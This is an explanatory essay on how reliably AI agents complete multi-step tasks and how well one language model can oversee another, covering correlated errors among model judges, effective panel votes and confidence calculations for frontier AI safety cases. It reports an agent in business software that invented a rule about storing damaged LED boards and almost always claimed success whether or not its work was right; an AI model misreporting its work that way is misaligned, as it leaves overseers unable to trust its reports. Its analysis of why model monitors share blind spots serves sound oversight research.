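A language model that works as an agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, multiplying gives a 36% chance that they all succeed. This is the chance of completing the task only if any single failed step ruins it. An agent that notices and repairs four out of five failed steps leaves 1% of steps wrong, so it completes 82% of tasks.

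Multiplication can also be too optimistic if errors spread. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten at the start. No step has failed yet, but each of the 20 steps then succeeds only 90% of the time instead of 99%. If all the steps must succeed, the agent completes

0.9 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.1 × 0.90²⁰ = 75% of tasks.

An engineer who tested single steps on tasks the agent had understood would calculate 0.99²⁰ and get 82%, which is too high. An engineer who averaged over the steps of complete runs would find a success rate of 98.1% per step, calculate 0.981²⁰ and get 68%. That is too low because the failed steps are concentrated in the tasks the agent misunderstood.

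Another of Sánchez's tests suggests how large the error can be. Agents searched a folder of financial documents for answers that took between two and five linked look-ups. With irrelevant documents in the folder, six models averaged 97% correct on questions that needed two look-ups, which implies a success rate of 98.6% per look-up. Multiplying that rate across five look-ups would predict 93%, but the models averaged 57%. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, and they may have been harder in other ways.

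The step success rate also depends on what counts as a success. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked in business-management software. The agent got error messages for coding mistakes such as wrong field names, but usually not for poor business decisions. In one case, it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge. It almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right, so engineers would have learned little about how many tasks it completed correctly by counting steps without error messages.

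Asking the agent how likely it is to complete the whole task avoids the need to multiply confidence scores, but its answer can still be overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after each of 100 software repairs. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% before work began, but only 22% of its repairs succeeded. The estimates of GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually fell during the work, but they fell about as much for repairs that succeeded as for those that failed.

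Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, the recalibration method that Ruchkin and colleagues used for their monitors, reduced it to 0.01. But the AUROC of the original estimates was only 0.58, and recalibration doesn't improve how the estimates rank tasks. The recalibrated score for each task was therefore close to the average success rate of 35%, which engineers can get by counting completed tasks.

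### When one model checks another

Developers often have one language model check another's answers. If a wrong answer gets through only when both models are wrong, the two form an AND gate. For a system that accepts an answer when two models give the same one, the probability of accepting a wrong answer is

P(both wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the second factor for 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a separate collection of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. These percentages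 don't show how often both models are wrong, so engineers can't use them alone as a joint failure probability.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The researchers had nine models grade free-text answers without an answer key. The graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

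Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. An engineer who takes a failure probability from another model's grades may therefore understate that probability, and the AND gate may then add further error.

### Do different model families help?

An obvious remedy is to pair models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. Their main comparison used simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal values instead of its text.

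| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second type of classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

In both cases, errors were less correlated between models from different families, but false agreement hardly changed, and it rose slightly with the second type of classifier. The formula for joint failures shows why. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, a correlation of 0.36 gives 9.8% false agreement and a correlation of 0.26 gives 8.2%. Even independent models would both accept 4% of false claims. Halving each model's error rate to 10% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce false agreement much more, to 4.2%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, so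 the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without labelled data. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The share of pairs on which both models accept both claims is therefore a lower limit on false agreement. Engineers could run this check on claims from actual use, but a low result would not show that the models fail independently. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because neither model contradicts itself.

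### Nine judges and two votes

Adding more models to a panel helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average error correlation between two models was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes:

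n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this correlation, the votes of even an unlimited number of models would equal only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best single member on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time.

The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so nine models can't be treated as two independent ones at an AND gate. The models were wrong on about 32% of the pairs on average, so two independent models would both be wrong on about 11%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, or 5.1%, which is the figure a risk calculation should use. Multiplying their error rates would give about 0.004%. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous sentences, since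 Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies Kohli's formula to 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping. The 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed each of them. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

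Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a higher correlation between models' forecast errors, which is a different measure. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about events that had since been settled. The average error correlation between two models was 0.77, where an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1. The 0.77 therefore can't go into the formula for joint failures, but it does mean that averaging the three forecasts would remove little of their error. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

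### Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can't count catastrophes to estimate how often a model causes one. Some researchers instead propose safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and John Rushby, also calculates how confident someone should be in the conclusion.

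Assessors first check that the lower claims, if true, really imply the claim above them. They then give a probability to each of the lowest claims and to each assumption that links one level to the next. Two rules pass these probabilities upwards:

- **Product.** Multiply all the probabilities.
- **Sum of doubts.** Subtract each probability from 1, add up the results, and subtract the total from 1. This gives a lower limit on the confidence in the top claim.

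*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both rules to part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. The claim in this part is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do so, the developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and switch off the model within one more day. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying these by four further probabilities for the linking assumptions gave 0.2. The sum-of-doubts rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0.

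To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion by either rule, each of the seven probabilities must be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expect such high probabilities to be very hard to justify, especially for claims about future events, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

Barrett and colleagues write that both rules assume independent claims, but only the product rule needs that assumption. The sum of doubts works like adding probabilities at an OR gate, so it holds however the claims are related. In their example, one team and one budget might support detection, revision and shutdown alike. If the three claims tend to be true or false together as a result, the product understates the confidence. They also suggest that several different arguments for one claim could raise confidence in it. But if those arguments share a weakness, multiplying their doubts overstates the confidence,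 as it does for redundant detectors.

### Frequencies or degrees of belief?

The numbers in Assurance 2.0 are degrees of belief. Barrett and colleagues compare them to the confidence of a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sun. The forecaster's 95% is based on a record of past forecasts, but frontier AI has no similar record of safety cases that later proved true or false.

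Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities with a version of the Delphi method, a structured way to collect expert estimates, that replaces the experts with language models. They argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and potentially more transparent. But reproducible estimates can still be miscalibrated, and several models may agree because they make the same error.

Even if 95% confidence is well founded, the remaining 5% is the assessor's doubt, not the share of deployments that cause harm. As in Bloomfield and colleagues' experiment with safety experts, a small doubt can raise the risk considerably. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, and believes that the chance is 1 in 100 otherwise. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006, and more than four-fifths of it comes from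 the 5% doubt. This result is still a degree of belief, because it is calculated from the assessor's 95% confidence.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend calculating confidence this way mainly for less critical systems and treating the absolute values with caution. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to produce, but they think estimating them can improve a safety case by showing developers which doubts matter most.
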